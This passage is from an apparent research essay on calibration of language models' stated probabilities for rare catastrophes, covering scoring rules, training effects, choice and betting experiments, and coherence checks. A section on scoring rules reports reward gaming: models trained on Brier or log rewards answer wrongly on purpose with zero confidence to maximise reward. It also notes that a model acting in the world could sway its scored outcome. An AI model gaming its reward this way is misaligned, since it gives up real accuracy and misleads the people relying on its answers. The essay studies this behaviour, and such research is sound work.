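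These experiments are also evidence about whether a model that states bad probabilities has bad beliefs. Before Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama, its stated confidence was higher for a correct trivia answer than for an incorrect one about 59% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Scores from a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, were higher for the correct answer 82% of the time. The network therefore contained information about which answers were right, and its stated confidence reflected little of it. This looks more like a fault in reporting than a misperception. But nobody showed that the information guided the model's choices, which Herrmann and Levinstein would require before calling it a belief. A probe trained on trivia also did little better than chance on the common-sense questions.

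### Good scoring rules, bad results

A model that can influence the outcome it is scored on can exploit even a proper scoring rule, as the bank forecaster did by causing the failure she predicted. If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model can earn the maximum reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with the Brier score as its only reward, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

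Adding a point for a correct answer fixes this under the Brier score but not under the log score, whose penalties have no limit. With the log score, a model that is less than about 65% sure still gets more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under that reward fell from 21% to 2% on the hardest HotpotQA questions and from 63% to 20% on the easiest. A model couldn't influence its score this way if it only forecast a war, but it might if it also acted in the world.

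The training method can also undo the incentive that the scoring rule creates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, takes several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. In its standard form, it then divides by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model writes 10% in one answer and 1% in another. Under the log score, 1% scores higher by 0.095 if the event doesn't happen, and 10% scores higher by 2.3 if it does, so 10% is better on average. But dividing by the spread makes these two gaps the same size, so training favors 1%, which scores higher nine times out of ten.

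Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrated the effect with simulated events whose true probabilities they had set. Standard GRPO pushed forecasts to the lowest number allowed for events with a probability below 50%, and to the highest for events above 50%. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, forecasts matched the true probabilities almost perfectly. The same change also fixed the problem in a language model trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Turtel and colleagues found the effect in forecasts of news events, where 39% of forecasts fell in the bottom or top tenth of the scale with standard GRPO, compared with 8% without the division. In one case, the model's reasoning described the chance of a politician saying a word 20 times as "almost zero", but its forecast was 0.

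For a 1-in-1,000 event, standard GRPO would push the stated probability as low as the format allows. The lowest number allowed in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments was 1%, so a method that always pushes small probabilities down would have overstated the event's probability tenfold.

A cap on the log score's penalty has the same effect on a model as on a human forecaster. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a way to train forecasting agents, with a log-score option that treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Under this option, reporting zero gives the best expected score for any belief below about 0.27%. A model trained this way could correctly estimate a catastrophe's probability at 1 in 1,000 and still learn to report zero.

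### When a missed disaster costs more than a false alarm

Suppose raters punish a missed disaster more than a false alarm. A model believes a disaster has probability *p* and reports *r*. It loses *k*(1 − *r*)² if the disaster happens and *r*² if it doesn't, so its expected loss is

*kp*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

Raising *r* slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 2*kp*(1 − *r*) and increases the second at a rate of 2(1 − *p*)*r*. The two rates balance when

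*r* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

With *k* = 10, a belief of 0.1% becomes a report of 0.99%. The log score gives the same formula, because multiplying the penalty by *k* has the same effect as multiplying the odds of the disaster by *k*. A model with this reward exaggerates even if it knows the chance exactly, whereas the cautious expert Harris and colleagues describe exaggerates only when unsure of it.

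For more common events, the formula with *k* = 10 predicts that a belief of 1% becomes a report of 9.2%, and a belief of 10% becomes 53%. Risk aversion and probability weighting exaggerate a 10% chance far less. A researcher could therefore test for this cause using severe events that are common enough for their frequency to be measured, such as deaths in hospital. In Nel's results, the models' low forecasts were too low, which is evidence against a large *k* for events in general, but raters may be stricter about disasters.

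Training data that overrepresents rare outcomes can have the same effect without any rater. Bereket and Leskovec gave their model equal numbers of gene-editing experiments with and without a strong effect. If strong effects actually occur in 1% of cases, balancing the data multiplies their odds by 99. A model that learns from this data should then report 9% for a case with a true chance of 0.1%. This would be a misperception if the model also acted on the 9%. Sets of forecasting questions could have a similar bias, because people tend to ask about events that seem likely enough to be interesting.

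A scoring rule can penalize underestimates and overestimates unequally and still give the true probability the best score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes such a rule for rare events, which penalizes an estimate that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. Unequal penalties should affect only a model that hasn't fully learned to report the probability that scores best. Tan and colleagues found that, among rewards that all favored honest confidence, those that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more overconfident models.

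### From common events to rare ones

We can't infer much about 1-in-1,000 events from the calibration gains above. If Turtel and colleagues' model had changed every 0.1% forecast to 1%, its calibration error would have changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Even if a tenth of their 10,000 original questions had concerned 1-in-1,000 events, only about one of those events would have happened.

A squared-error reward is also nearly flat near zero, so other parts of the reward easily outweigh it. Turtel and colleagues gave the worst possible score, −1, to an answer with no readable probability. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trained agents on live questions over eight days and improved their forecasts, used the same rule. Under this rule, one unreadable answer loses as much reward as stating 1% instead of 0.1% for a 1-in-1,000 event loses, on average, over about 12,000 answers.

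Developers usually also penalize a model for moving far from an earlier version of itself. In theory, training then multiplies the likelihood of one answer relative to another by *e* raised to the power (difference in average reward ÷ β), where β is the weight on the penalty. Turtel and colleagues started standard GRPO with a β of 0.005, though they kept updating the earlier version, which weakens the restraint. If the earlier version were fixed and the correct probability were 0.1%, a squared-error reward with that β would raise the likelihood of answering 0.1% rather than 1% by only 1.6%. A log reward would almost quadruple it. If the model had learned from text to write 1% ten times as often as 0.1%, the squared-error reward would barely change that ratio.

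*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rewards, including the Brier, log and spherical scores. All of them reduced calibration error, and the log score reduced it most. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the original model. This suggests that training on checked outcomes can correct a tendency to state probabilities that are too high, at least for events that happen often enough to check. Whether the correction extends to catastrophes depends on what the model learned. A model that learned to start from how often such events happen might do the same for catastrophes, but one that learned to subtract a few percentage points would turn 1% into zero.

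The experiments on new subjects give limited reason for optimism. The models were only tested on a different kind of quiz from the one they were trained on, and on unfamiliar questions the confidences that Damani and colleagues' model assigned to contradictory answers still added up to more than 100%. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) list calibration on data unlike the training data among the problems that future work must solve.

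Researchers could train models on rare events with known chances, such as drawing the one marked ball from a thousand. They could then reward a model for how close its stated probability is to the true one, without waiting for the event to happen. If the model learned to say 0.1% for the ball but still said 1% for a catastrophe, that would rule out an inability to state small probabilities as the reason.

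### Severe outcomes and worried users

If training has taught models to sound careful about disasters, they should state a higher risk when the outcome is worse, even if the evidence is the same. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) came close to testing this in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models sets of simulated probabilities and asked them to choose the best of seven descriptions, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The same probabilities appeared in six stories, including a flood, a cancer diagnosis, a restaurant recommendation and a hike to see the northern lights.

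The story alone could change how well a model's words followed the numbers. The story mattered less when the researchers supplied a summary of the probabilities, which suggests that part of the effect came from difficulty reading the data. But their measure recorded only whether a model used stronger words for higher probabilities. It would miss a model that described every flood risk one step too strongly, because the order of its words would still be right. Comparing the words chosen for floods and restaurants at the same probability would show whether severity raises the stated risk. The lowest typical probability in the experiment was 5%, so this comparison still wouldn't cover risks near 1 in 1,000.

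Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Severity and tone affected whether the model answered, not how high a number it gave. Refusals can still distort an average if models refuse more often when they would have given unusually high or low numbers.

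If training on human ratings has taught a model to say what users want to hear, a user's opinions could also affect the probabilities it states. A researcher could test this by asking a model the same question about extinction twice, once as a user who says they are terrified of AI and once as a user who calls that fear absurd. A layperson's opinion is very weak evidence about extinction, so a large difference between the answers would point to a reporting incentive. The test would be less clear if the users said they were experts, because a model could reasonably change its belief after learning what an expert thinks.

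## Choice experiments with language models

A model that reports a higher risk of extinction to a frightened user than to a dismissive one may still hold the same belief in both conversations. The choices it recommends to each user could help show whether its belief changed. Yamin and colleagues tested how closely models' reports and choices match in medical diagnosis, where researchers can compare both with the patient's actual condition.

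The study drew 200 patients from each of four sources: data on heart disease, data on diabetes, and two probability models that a pediatrician had built for fever and for crying. It presented every patient five times to each of GPT-5 with long reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the language model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, so that it could not fit its choice to a number it had just written, it read the same description and chose ill, not ill, or no diagnosis.

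### Does the report contain everything that guides the choice?

If the report is what the model believes, the true outcome should not help predict the diagnosis among patients with the same report. Suppose a model reports a 10% chance of illness for every patient in a group, but half of them have a 5% chance and half have a 15% chance. If the model diagnoses illness only in the second half, the patients it diagnoses are ill three times as often as the others, so the outcome does help predict the diagnosis.

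The test works whatever the model values. The expected value of a diagnosis is its value if the patient is ill times the chance of illness, plus its value if the patient is healthy times the chance of health. Those values are the same for every patient, so a diagnosis has the same expected value for any two patients with the same chance of illness. A model with a strong aversion to missing an illness will diagnose more of the patients with a 10% chance as ill, but it won't pick out the ones who really are. The same holds for probability weighting, because a model that treats 10% as 18% does so for every patient in the group. Risk attitudes therefore cannot explain a failure, so the researcher doesn't need to measure them.

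The test can detect information missing from a model's reports, but a model that exaggerates consistently could still pass. One that always reported ten times the probability it believed would pass, because it would report the same probability for two patients only if it held the same belief about both.

All 16 combinations of model and data source failed. To measure by how much, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each diagnosis from the report alone, and then from the report and the true outcome together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the outcome reduced the prediction error.

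| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, long reasoning | 4.2 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 22.8 | −2.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

The gains range from zero to about 23%, and GPT-5's were smaller with long reasoning in all four sources. The claim that all 16 failed is based on a separate statistical measure of dependence, which doesn't always agree with the table. Llama's diagnoses of crying children had the strongest dependence by that measure, but the outcome barely helped to predict them.

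A model might also treat some patients differently for reasons unrelated to their chance of illness, such as extra caution with older people. To allow for this, Yamin and colleagues gave the prediction program the patient's details as well as the report. The outcome still improved predictions in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 16%, though by only 0.01% in one of them.

This second result is hard to take at face value. A model has no information about a patient beyond the details in the prompt, so the outcome cannot help a program that already makes full use of those details. The remaining gain probably means that 200 patients were too few for the program to learn how each model used the details. The first comparison is more trustworthy because the program had to learn only how diagnoses vary with a single number.

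Even a genuine failure can come from random variation in the reported probability rather than systematic error. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the models' answers typically varied by 9 to 11 percentage points. A model whose answers average 10% might write 5% in one conversation and 15% in another. Its diagnosis in a third conversation is another noisy reading of the same belief, so it can add information that a single reported probability lacks. Smolin and Wilder reduced this problem by inferring each belief from 16 answers. Among the most capable models they tested, the remaining dependence between choices and outcomes averaged below 5%, relative to how common the outcome was.

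### Direction and scale

If a reported probability guides choices, a higher report should also shift them in a consistent direction. The advantage of diagnosing illness over diagnosing health is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the chance of illness, or of the weighted chance, so if it rises with the chance over any range, it rises over every range. Yamin and colleagues sorted the reports into bands and compared every pair, looking for cases where the higher band had a clearly lower share of "ill" diagnoses.

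They found no violations in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was Llama on diabetes, where half the comparisons went the wrong way. In eight combinations, the choice between giving no diagnosis and giving one of the two diagnoses moved in the wrong direction in up to a third of comparisons. GPT-5 with long reasoning had no violations of any kind, although it did not stand out in a separate check of whether its reports obeyed the rules of probability.

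A model that always reported ten times its belief would pass this test too. Smolin and Wilder's experiment can detect such exaggeration because they told models when to act. For example, they used three different prompts to set a threshold of 5%. In one, they told the model to screen a patient for kidney disease if the probability was at least 5%. In another, they said that missing a case was 19 times as bad as a needless screening. In the third, they offered a bet that gained 19 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. A model that follows any of these prompts should start screening or betting when its belief reaches 5%. If its reports were twice its beliefs, it would start when its report reached 10%.

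GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder tested, switched close to the instructed thresholds, which ranged from 5% to 33%. Weaker models missed the thresholds by more and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this reluctance to bet. The difference between bets and other prompts largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra. The results are good evidence against a large gap between the probabilities that model reports and its beliefs in the 5% to 33% range.

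The agreement may be less reassuring because the prompts told models to reason in writing before they chose, so a model could have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold. If training had taught it to write numbers that were too high, the same inflated number would determine both the report and the choice. That number would then be the model's belief, and the fault would be misperception. Researchers could test for this by asking for the choice with no written reasoning. If the model then acted on a lower probability, the inflation would come from writing a number.

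### Scoring rules stated in a prompt

Yamin and colleagues also told models how their probabilities would be scored. One version of the prompt said that the score would be the squared error, under which an honest report is best. Another said that it would be the absolute error, which rewards a very different answer. A model that believes the chance of illness is *p* and reports *r* loses 1 − *r* if the patient is ill and *r* if not. Its expected loss is

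*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*r*.

If *p* is below 50%, raising *r* increases the average loss, so the best report is zero. If *p* is above 50%, the best report is 100%. A model with a belief of 10% loses 0.18 on average if it reports 10%, but only 0.10 if it reports zero.

The table shows how far reports typically moved, in percentage points. The first column gives the variation between repeats of the standard question, and the others give the difference from the standard question when the prompt changed.

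| Model | Between repeats | Told squared error | Told absolute error | Told to use Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, long reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

For every model except Llama, mentioning absolute error changed the reports about as much as asking the same question again did. Llama's reports changed much more, but they changed just as much when the prompt mentioned squared error, which gives no reason to change an honest report. Llama therefore seems to have reacted to the extra text rather than the incentive.

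This may mean that models don't pursue a reward merely because a prompt describes it. But the prompt for absolute error also asked for "your best probability estimate", and a model could reasonably have obeyed that request and ignored the scoring. The models may also have failed to work out that zero or 100% was the best answer, since the instructions allowed only two lines of output (although some models could reason before answering). The test also has little power for unlikely conditions, because a model's answers already vary by more than five percentage points, which would hide a drop from 5% to zero but not one from 30% to zero.

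Researchers could separate some of these explanations by removing the request for a best estimate and by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which report minimises the expected loss. If the model answers "zero" to that question but still reports 10% when scored, it can work out the incentive but doesn't act on it.

Under either reading, the result is weak evidence about rewards in training, because a model's stated probabilities can be unaffected by a reward described in the prompt and still be shaped by earlier rewards. The result matters more for methods, because experimenters can vary a person's payment to test whether risk aversion or probability weighting is distorting a report, but describing different payments to a model may have no effect. Stated payoffs seem to have more effect when the prompt asks for a decision, since GPT-5.6 Terra did adjust its choices to the odds of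 a bet. But the two studies used different models, so the difference may instead arise because newer models follow such instructions better.

### Bets against a market

In an earlier experiment, models often bet against their own reported probabilities. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Metaculus forecasting questions that opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers obtained each model's probability both as a written number and from its next-word probabilities. They then showed the model the market's odds and asked it to place bets that would maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

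Suppose a ticket costs *q* dollars and pays $1 if an event happens, and a bettor believes the event has a probability *p* greater than *q*. A bettor who maximises expected money should spend everything on tickets. A bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of their money should spend a share (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of it, which is 5.3% if they believe the probability is 10% and the ticket costs 5 cents. Either bettor should bet on the event only if they think it is more likely than the price implies.

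No model chose the side that matched its report more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been. The sides a model chose under the two goals were highly correlated, so the bets were not random. Most models could also bet correctly on simple gambles such as a fair coin.

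However, the prompt described the market as fair. A model that accepted this had reason to replace its own probability with the market's, and neither side of a fair bet has an expected profit. Its bet therefore need not match the probability it stated before seeing the odds. Asking for the probability again after showing the odds would remove this problem. Smolin and Wilder avoid it because they set the odds themselves, and those odds contained no information about the patient.

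Pal and colleagues also found that accuracy and calibration poorly predicted whether a model acted on its reports. In some cases the better-calibrated models were less consistent. A good record on scored forecasts therefore doesn't show that a model acts on its forecasts.

In another of their tests, the result depended heavily on how they measured a model's confidence. They told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept those answers. A model that acts on its confidence should keep its confident answers more often, which would give a score near +1, while the reverse pattern would give −1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when they measured its confidence by how often it gave the same answer, but 0.04 when they used its next-word probabilities.

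### Wagers in play money

A model that can choose the size of its bet can express how strongly it favors a side. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models had correctly answered each of 100 questions in mathematics and logic. In half of the runs they only made predictions, and in the other half they also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins of play money on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million coins and were told to finish with as many as possible.

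Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy varied more with the size of the stake. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, compared with 89% for stakes between 10,000 and 40,000 coins and 99% (168 of 170) for larger stakes.

The stakes ranked the predictions well, but they can't be converted into probabilities. A model made 150 predictions in each round and could not stake more than it owned. To maximise its expected balance in the first round, it should have staked 100,000 coins on each of its ten surest predictions and almost nothing on the rest. A tiny stake may therefore simply mean that other predictions looked safer. Stakes also reflect caution. In one run, Qwen 3 Max staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round and much more in later rounds. Its confidence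 was surely not that low at first, since the questions were of the same kind throughout.

Bets at even odds are also unsuitable for rare events, because they show only whether a belief is above or below 50%. To distinguish a belief of 0.1% from one of 1%, the bet would need odds between about 99/1 and 999/1.

### Fitting prospect theory to models

A bet reflects attitude to risk as well as belief, so several groups have tried to measure models' risk attitudes separately, using lotteries with stated probabilities. Most fitted the curves of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. The theory combines probability weighting with a function that values money differently for gains and losses.

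The early studies disagree about how language models weight probabilities. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro lists of paired lotteries and recorded where each model switched from one column to the other. They concluded that the models generally gave small chances too much weight, though to very different degrees. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, looked for the sure amount that a model treated as equal to a gamble. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo gave the correct weight to chances of a gain, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted chances of a loss more than people do.

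The other seven models in Ross and colleagues' study, including Gemini 1.0 Pro, switched too inconsistently to analyse, but Jia and colleagues reported a weighting curve for Gemini 1.0 Pro. A researcher can always calculate a best-fitting curve, even for choices it describes poorly.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, therefore checked the fit first. They put 35 pairs of lotteries to seven models, 256 times each, and fitted the weighting curve

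*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, the curve leaves chances unchanged. A lower γ gives small chances too much weight, and a higher γ gives them too little. The curve fitted two models poorly, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows what the fitted curves imply for the other five models, alongside an estimate for people. The last column is an extrapolation, because none of the lotteries had a chance as low as 1 in 1,000.

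| | γ | Weight on a 10% chance | Weight on a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.685 | 17% | 0.87% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 19% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 14% | 0.36% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.867 | 13% | 0.25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.888 | 0.14% | almost 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.645 | 0.03% | almost 0 |

Three of these models exaggerate small chances, as people tend to, but two seem to ignore a 10% chance almost entirely. It is unclear how well the curves describe models in ordinary use. To imitate a person's quick answer, Wang and colleagues turned off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. A model allowed to do the arithmetic could weight chances correctly.

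The curves also changed with the wording. Wang and colleagues first found the probability each model treated as equivalent to a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely" by offering it a choice between a lottery with a stated chance and a lottery described by the phrase. They then replaced the numerical probabilities in the original lotteries with the closest matching phrases. For most models, γ rose and loss aversion changed. The larger models also changed, but less.

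The story around a gamble can matter even more. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), five models chose between a safe option, a moderate risk and a large risk, all with the same expected gain. They chose the large risk 86% of the time when the story was about a losing sports team, but less than 1% of the time when the game was tied. In a story about changing careers, the models were instead more cautious when they faced a loss. In a crisis at sea, they matched the opponent's move 75% of the time when facing a loss and 45% when facing a gain, and almost never escalated. When Payne gave two of the models the same options in purely mathematical form, the effect of gains and losses disappeared.

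A researcher therefore can't measure a model's weighting curve with lotteries and use it to correct the model's choices about nuclear war, because a curve measured in one scenario may be wrong for another.

These curves also can't reveal misperception, because the prompt states the chance and leaves the model nothing to misjudge. They measure only how the model uses the chance when it chooses. A model with the human γ of 0.685 could treat a 1-in-1,000 chance as 0.87% in a lottery and still report 0.1% when a user asks for the probability. Weighting is a problem for probabilities that researchers infer from a model's choices, but it doesn't obviously explain a written answer of 1%, because a model answering a question isn't choosing between gambles.

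### A proposal: compound bets for models

Researchers could adapt the racetrack test, which used compound bets to separate a love of risk from distorted probabilities. None of the studies above did this, so the following is only a proposal.

The researcher offers a model tickets that pay 1,000 points with a stated chance in a random draw, then finds the smallest guaranteed number of points the model will accept instead of each ticket. Suppose the model accepts 179 points for a ticket with a 10% chance, 67 points for one with a 1% chance and 30 points for one with a 0.1% chance. The expected payments are 100, 10 and 1 points, so the model overvalues all three tickets. It could be doing this because it prefers large prizes or because it treats the chances as 17.9%, 6.7% and 3.0%.

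The researcher then offers a ticket that pays only if a draw with a 10% chance and a second draw with a 1% chance both succeed, which is again a 0.1% chance overall. If the model values large prizes disproportionately, it should price this ticket at 30 points, the same as the single draw. If it distorts each chance separately, it should price the ticket at 12 points, because 17.9% of 6.7% is 1.2%. A price near 12 points would therefore be evidence against the first explanation. A price near 30 points would leave the cause open, as at the racetrack, because the model might have combined the chances before distorting them.

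A strong model that is allowed to calculate may well value both tickets at 1 point. That would be the most useful result, because the researcher could then infer the model's beliefs from the values it gives other tickets, provided it values them in the same way. The next tickets would depend on real events that happen about once in 1,000 cases, such as a rare complication of a routine operation, but would not state that frequency. If the model reports a probability of 1% and values the ticket at 10 points, it believes the 1%, and its valuation should fall to 1 point once the researcher tells it the true frequency. If it reports 1% but values the ticket at 1 point from the start, its belief is correct and only its report is exaggerated.

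## Checks when the event almost never happens

The last step of that proposal compares a report with a known frequency, but finding that frequency for global catastrophes would take a very large number of possible events. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the events that a forecaster puts at 1% happen 1% or 0.1% of the time. Of 500 independent possible events, she should expect 5 to happen in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If she concludes that the rate is 1% whenever at least two happen, she will be wrong about 4% of the time when the rate is 1% and 9% of the time when it is 0.1%. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% equally well takes 5,000 possible events, and each further tenfold drop in the rates takes ten times as many.

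If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the event hasn't happened in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a probability of 1% takes about 300 trials without the event, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, which gives an upper bound of about 3.7% a year, too high to rule out an annual probability of either 1% or 0.1%.

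Catastrophes that share a cause give even less information. A war between great powers could bring nuclear strikes, a collapse of trade and an engineered epidemic in the same year. Suppose 500 forecasting questions fall into 50 groups of ten, and the events in each group either all happen or all fail to happen. The researcher then has 50 trials instead of 500. Even if the true rate is 1%, there is a 61% chance that nothing happens, and a clean record gives an upper bound of 6% instead of 0.6%. Even if the correlation between events in a group is only 0.5, ten of them give about as much information as 1.8 independent events. More forecasters don't help, because a thousand forecasts of one war share a single outcome. For extinction, anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was.

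Researchers have proposed several substitutes for a long record, but each can detect only some kinds of distortion.

### Scores for tiny probabilities

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* constructs a family of shifted-power scores that are more sensitive near zero than the quadratic score. If the true probability is *q* and the report is *p*, the loss is

∫ (*t* − *q*) (*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, taken from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*.

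The first factor makes the loss grow faster as the report moves away from the truth. The second makes a gap of a given size increase the loss more near zero, and a larger α strengthens this effect. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite for a report of zero, where the log score can be infinite. For any settings, the loss is smallest when the report equals the true probability.

The choice of α determines which errors are penalized most. These examples assume a true chance of 0.1% and ignore ε. With α = 0, the loss is half the squared error, so reporting 1% gives 100 times the loss of reporting 0.01%. With α = 1.5, these two tenfold errors give the same loss. With α = 2, the overestimate gives only about a fifth of the underestimate's loss, and a tenfold overestimate gives the same loss whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

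The researchers designed these scores to judge estimates of how often a language model would choose a particular next word across random inputs, when the answer lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Scoring an estimate required the true probability, which nobody has for a catastrophe. Someone judging a forecaster could use the outcome instead, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score would still be proper. But the judge would again need hundreds of events, and until one happens, the lowest reported probability gets the best result under every score in the family.

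A shifted-power score is therefore most useful when the true chance is known, such as the chance of drawing the only marked ball among a thousand. In such cases it can reveal a tenfold exaggeration that squared error would hide, but it can't show what caused the exaggeration.

The choice of score can also change which forecaster or method ranks first. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the researchers' own estimation method beat its strongest rival in two of three small models and nearly tied in the third. When the score mainly penalized underestimates, the rival could win because it tended to overestimate. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, likewise found that conclusions about forecasts of world events varied greatly across proper scores. Someone who suspects that forecasts of catastrophe are inflated should avoid ranking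 forecasters by a score that penalizes overestimates only lightly.

### Do the parts add up to the whole?

Some checks need no outcomes at all. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, distinguish coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability, from agreement with the truth. When neither test is available, they suggest weaker ones, such as whether people give similar answers to similar questions. (The public's estimates of extinction failed that test badly when the format changed from percentages to "1 in X".)

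Suppose a forecaster believes that each of 20 independent causes has a 0.1% chance of producing a catastrophe, which makes the chance of at least one about 2%. If the lowest answer a survey allows is 1%, she enters 1% for every cause. Her answers imply a total risk of 18%, or 20% if no two causes can occur together. When asked for the chance of a catastrophe from any of the 20 causes, she answers 2%, and the mismatch reveals the effect of the 1% minimum on her earlier answers.

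Other distortions produce smaller mismatches. Every forecaster in the table reports about 1% for each cause, and the settings are the same as in the earlier examples.

| Why she reports about 1% for each cause | Risk implied by her 20 reports | Her report for "any of the 20" |
|---|---|---|
| The survey has a floor of 1% | 18% | 2% |
| Risk aversion (*a* = 0.5, log score) | 18% | 6.9% |
| Prelec weighting (α = 0.65, quadratic score) | 20% | 7.6% |
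| Missing a disaster costs ten times as much as a false alarm | 18% | 17% |
| She believes 1% for each cause | 18% | 18% |

Risk aversion and probability weighting exaggerate a 2% chance less than a 0.1% chance, so they also fail the check, but the check can't be used to distinguish between them. The last two forecasters pass or nearly pass, although one exaggerates because of her incentives and the other is wrong about every cause. Any distortion that multiplies all small chances by about the same factor will pass.

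Researchers can also compare an overall estimate with the sum of the estimates for individual cases. If a model gives each of 500 laboratories a 1% chance of a serious accident this year, its answers add up to five expected accidents. If it says in another conversation that it expects one accident every two years, at least one of the answers is wrong. The total may also be large enough to test against outcomes. If the 1% estimates are right and accidents at different laboratories are independent, the chance of a year without accidents is less than 1%.

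For a catastrophe, the cases can be scenarios. An expert might put the risk by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, and give rapid progress a 20% chance. If those are the only two possibilities, her overall estimate should be 0.26%, and an answer of 1% would suggest that she had pictured only the rapid case. The cases can also be years. Superforecasters' 9% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 averages about 0.12% a year. Anyone who accepts the 9% but puts next year's risk at 1% must expect the risk to fall.

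These checks work best when each question is asked in a separate conversation. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described a keen hiker and birdwatcher and asked models how likely it was that he drove a truck for a living, and how likely it was that he both drove a truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The second can't be more likely than the first. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the combined statement 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, relative to the truck alone, when the questions were asked separately than when they were in one prompt. A model that sees all the questions together can make its answers consistent, and a researcher would then learn little about how it answers each question alone.

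Coherence is some evidence of accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) cites earlier research in which giving more weight to coherent judges made combined estimates more accurate. But the forecaster in the last row of the table is perfectly coherent and still gives probabilities that are ten times too high.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Researchers can also pay forecasters for predicting one another's answers, as the 2022 tournament did for distant dates. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with good records into two independent groups and paying each person according to how close her answer is to the other group's median. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a forecaster who can be paid only if there is no catastrophe does best by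 reporting zero. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem because it pays forecasters without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people, who forecast ten short-term quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people closest to the actual outcomes. In a second group, the prizes went to those closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A third group knew that a random draw would decide the winners. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third's. On a measure that also covered high and low estimates, the group paid for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

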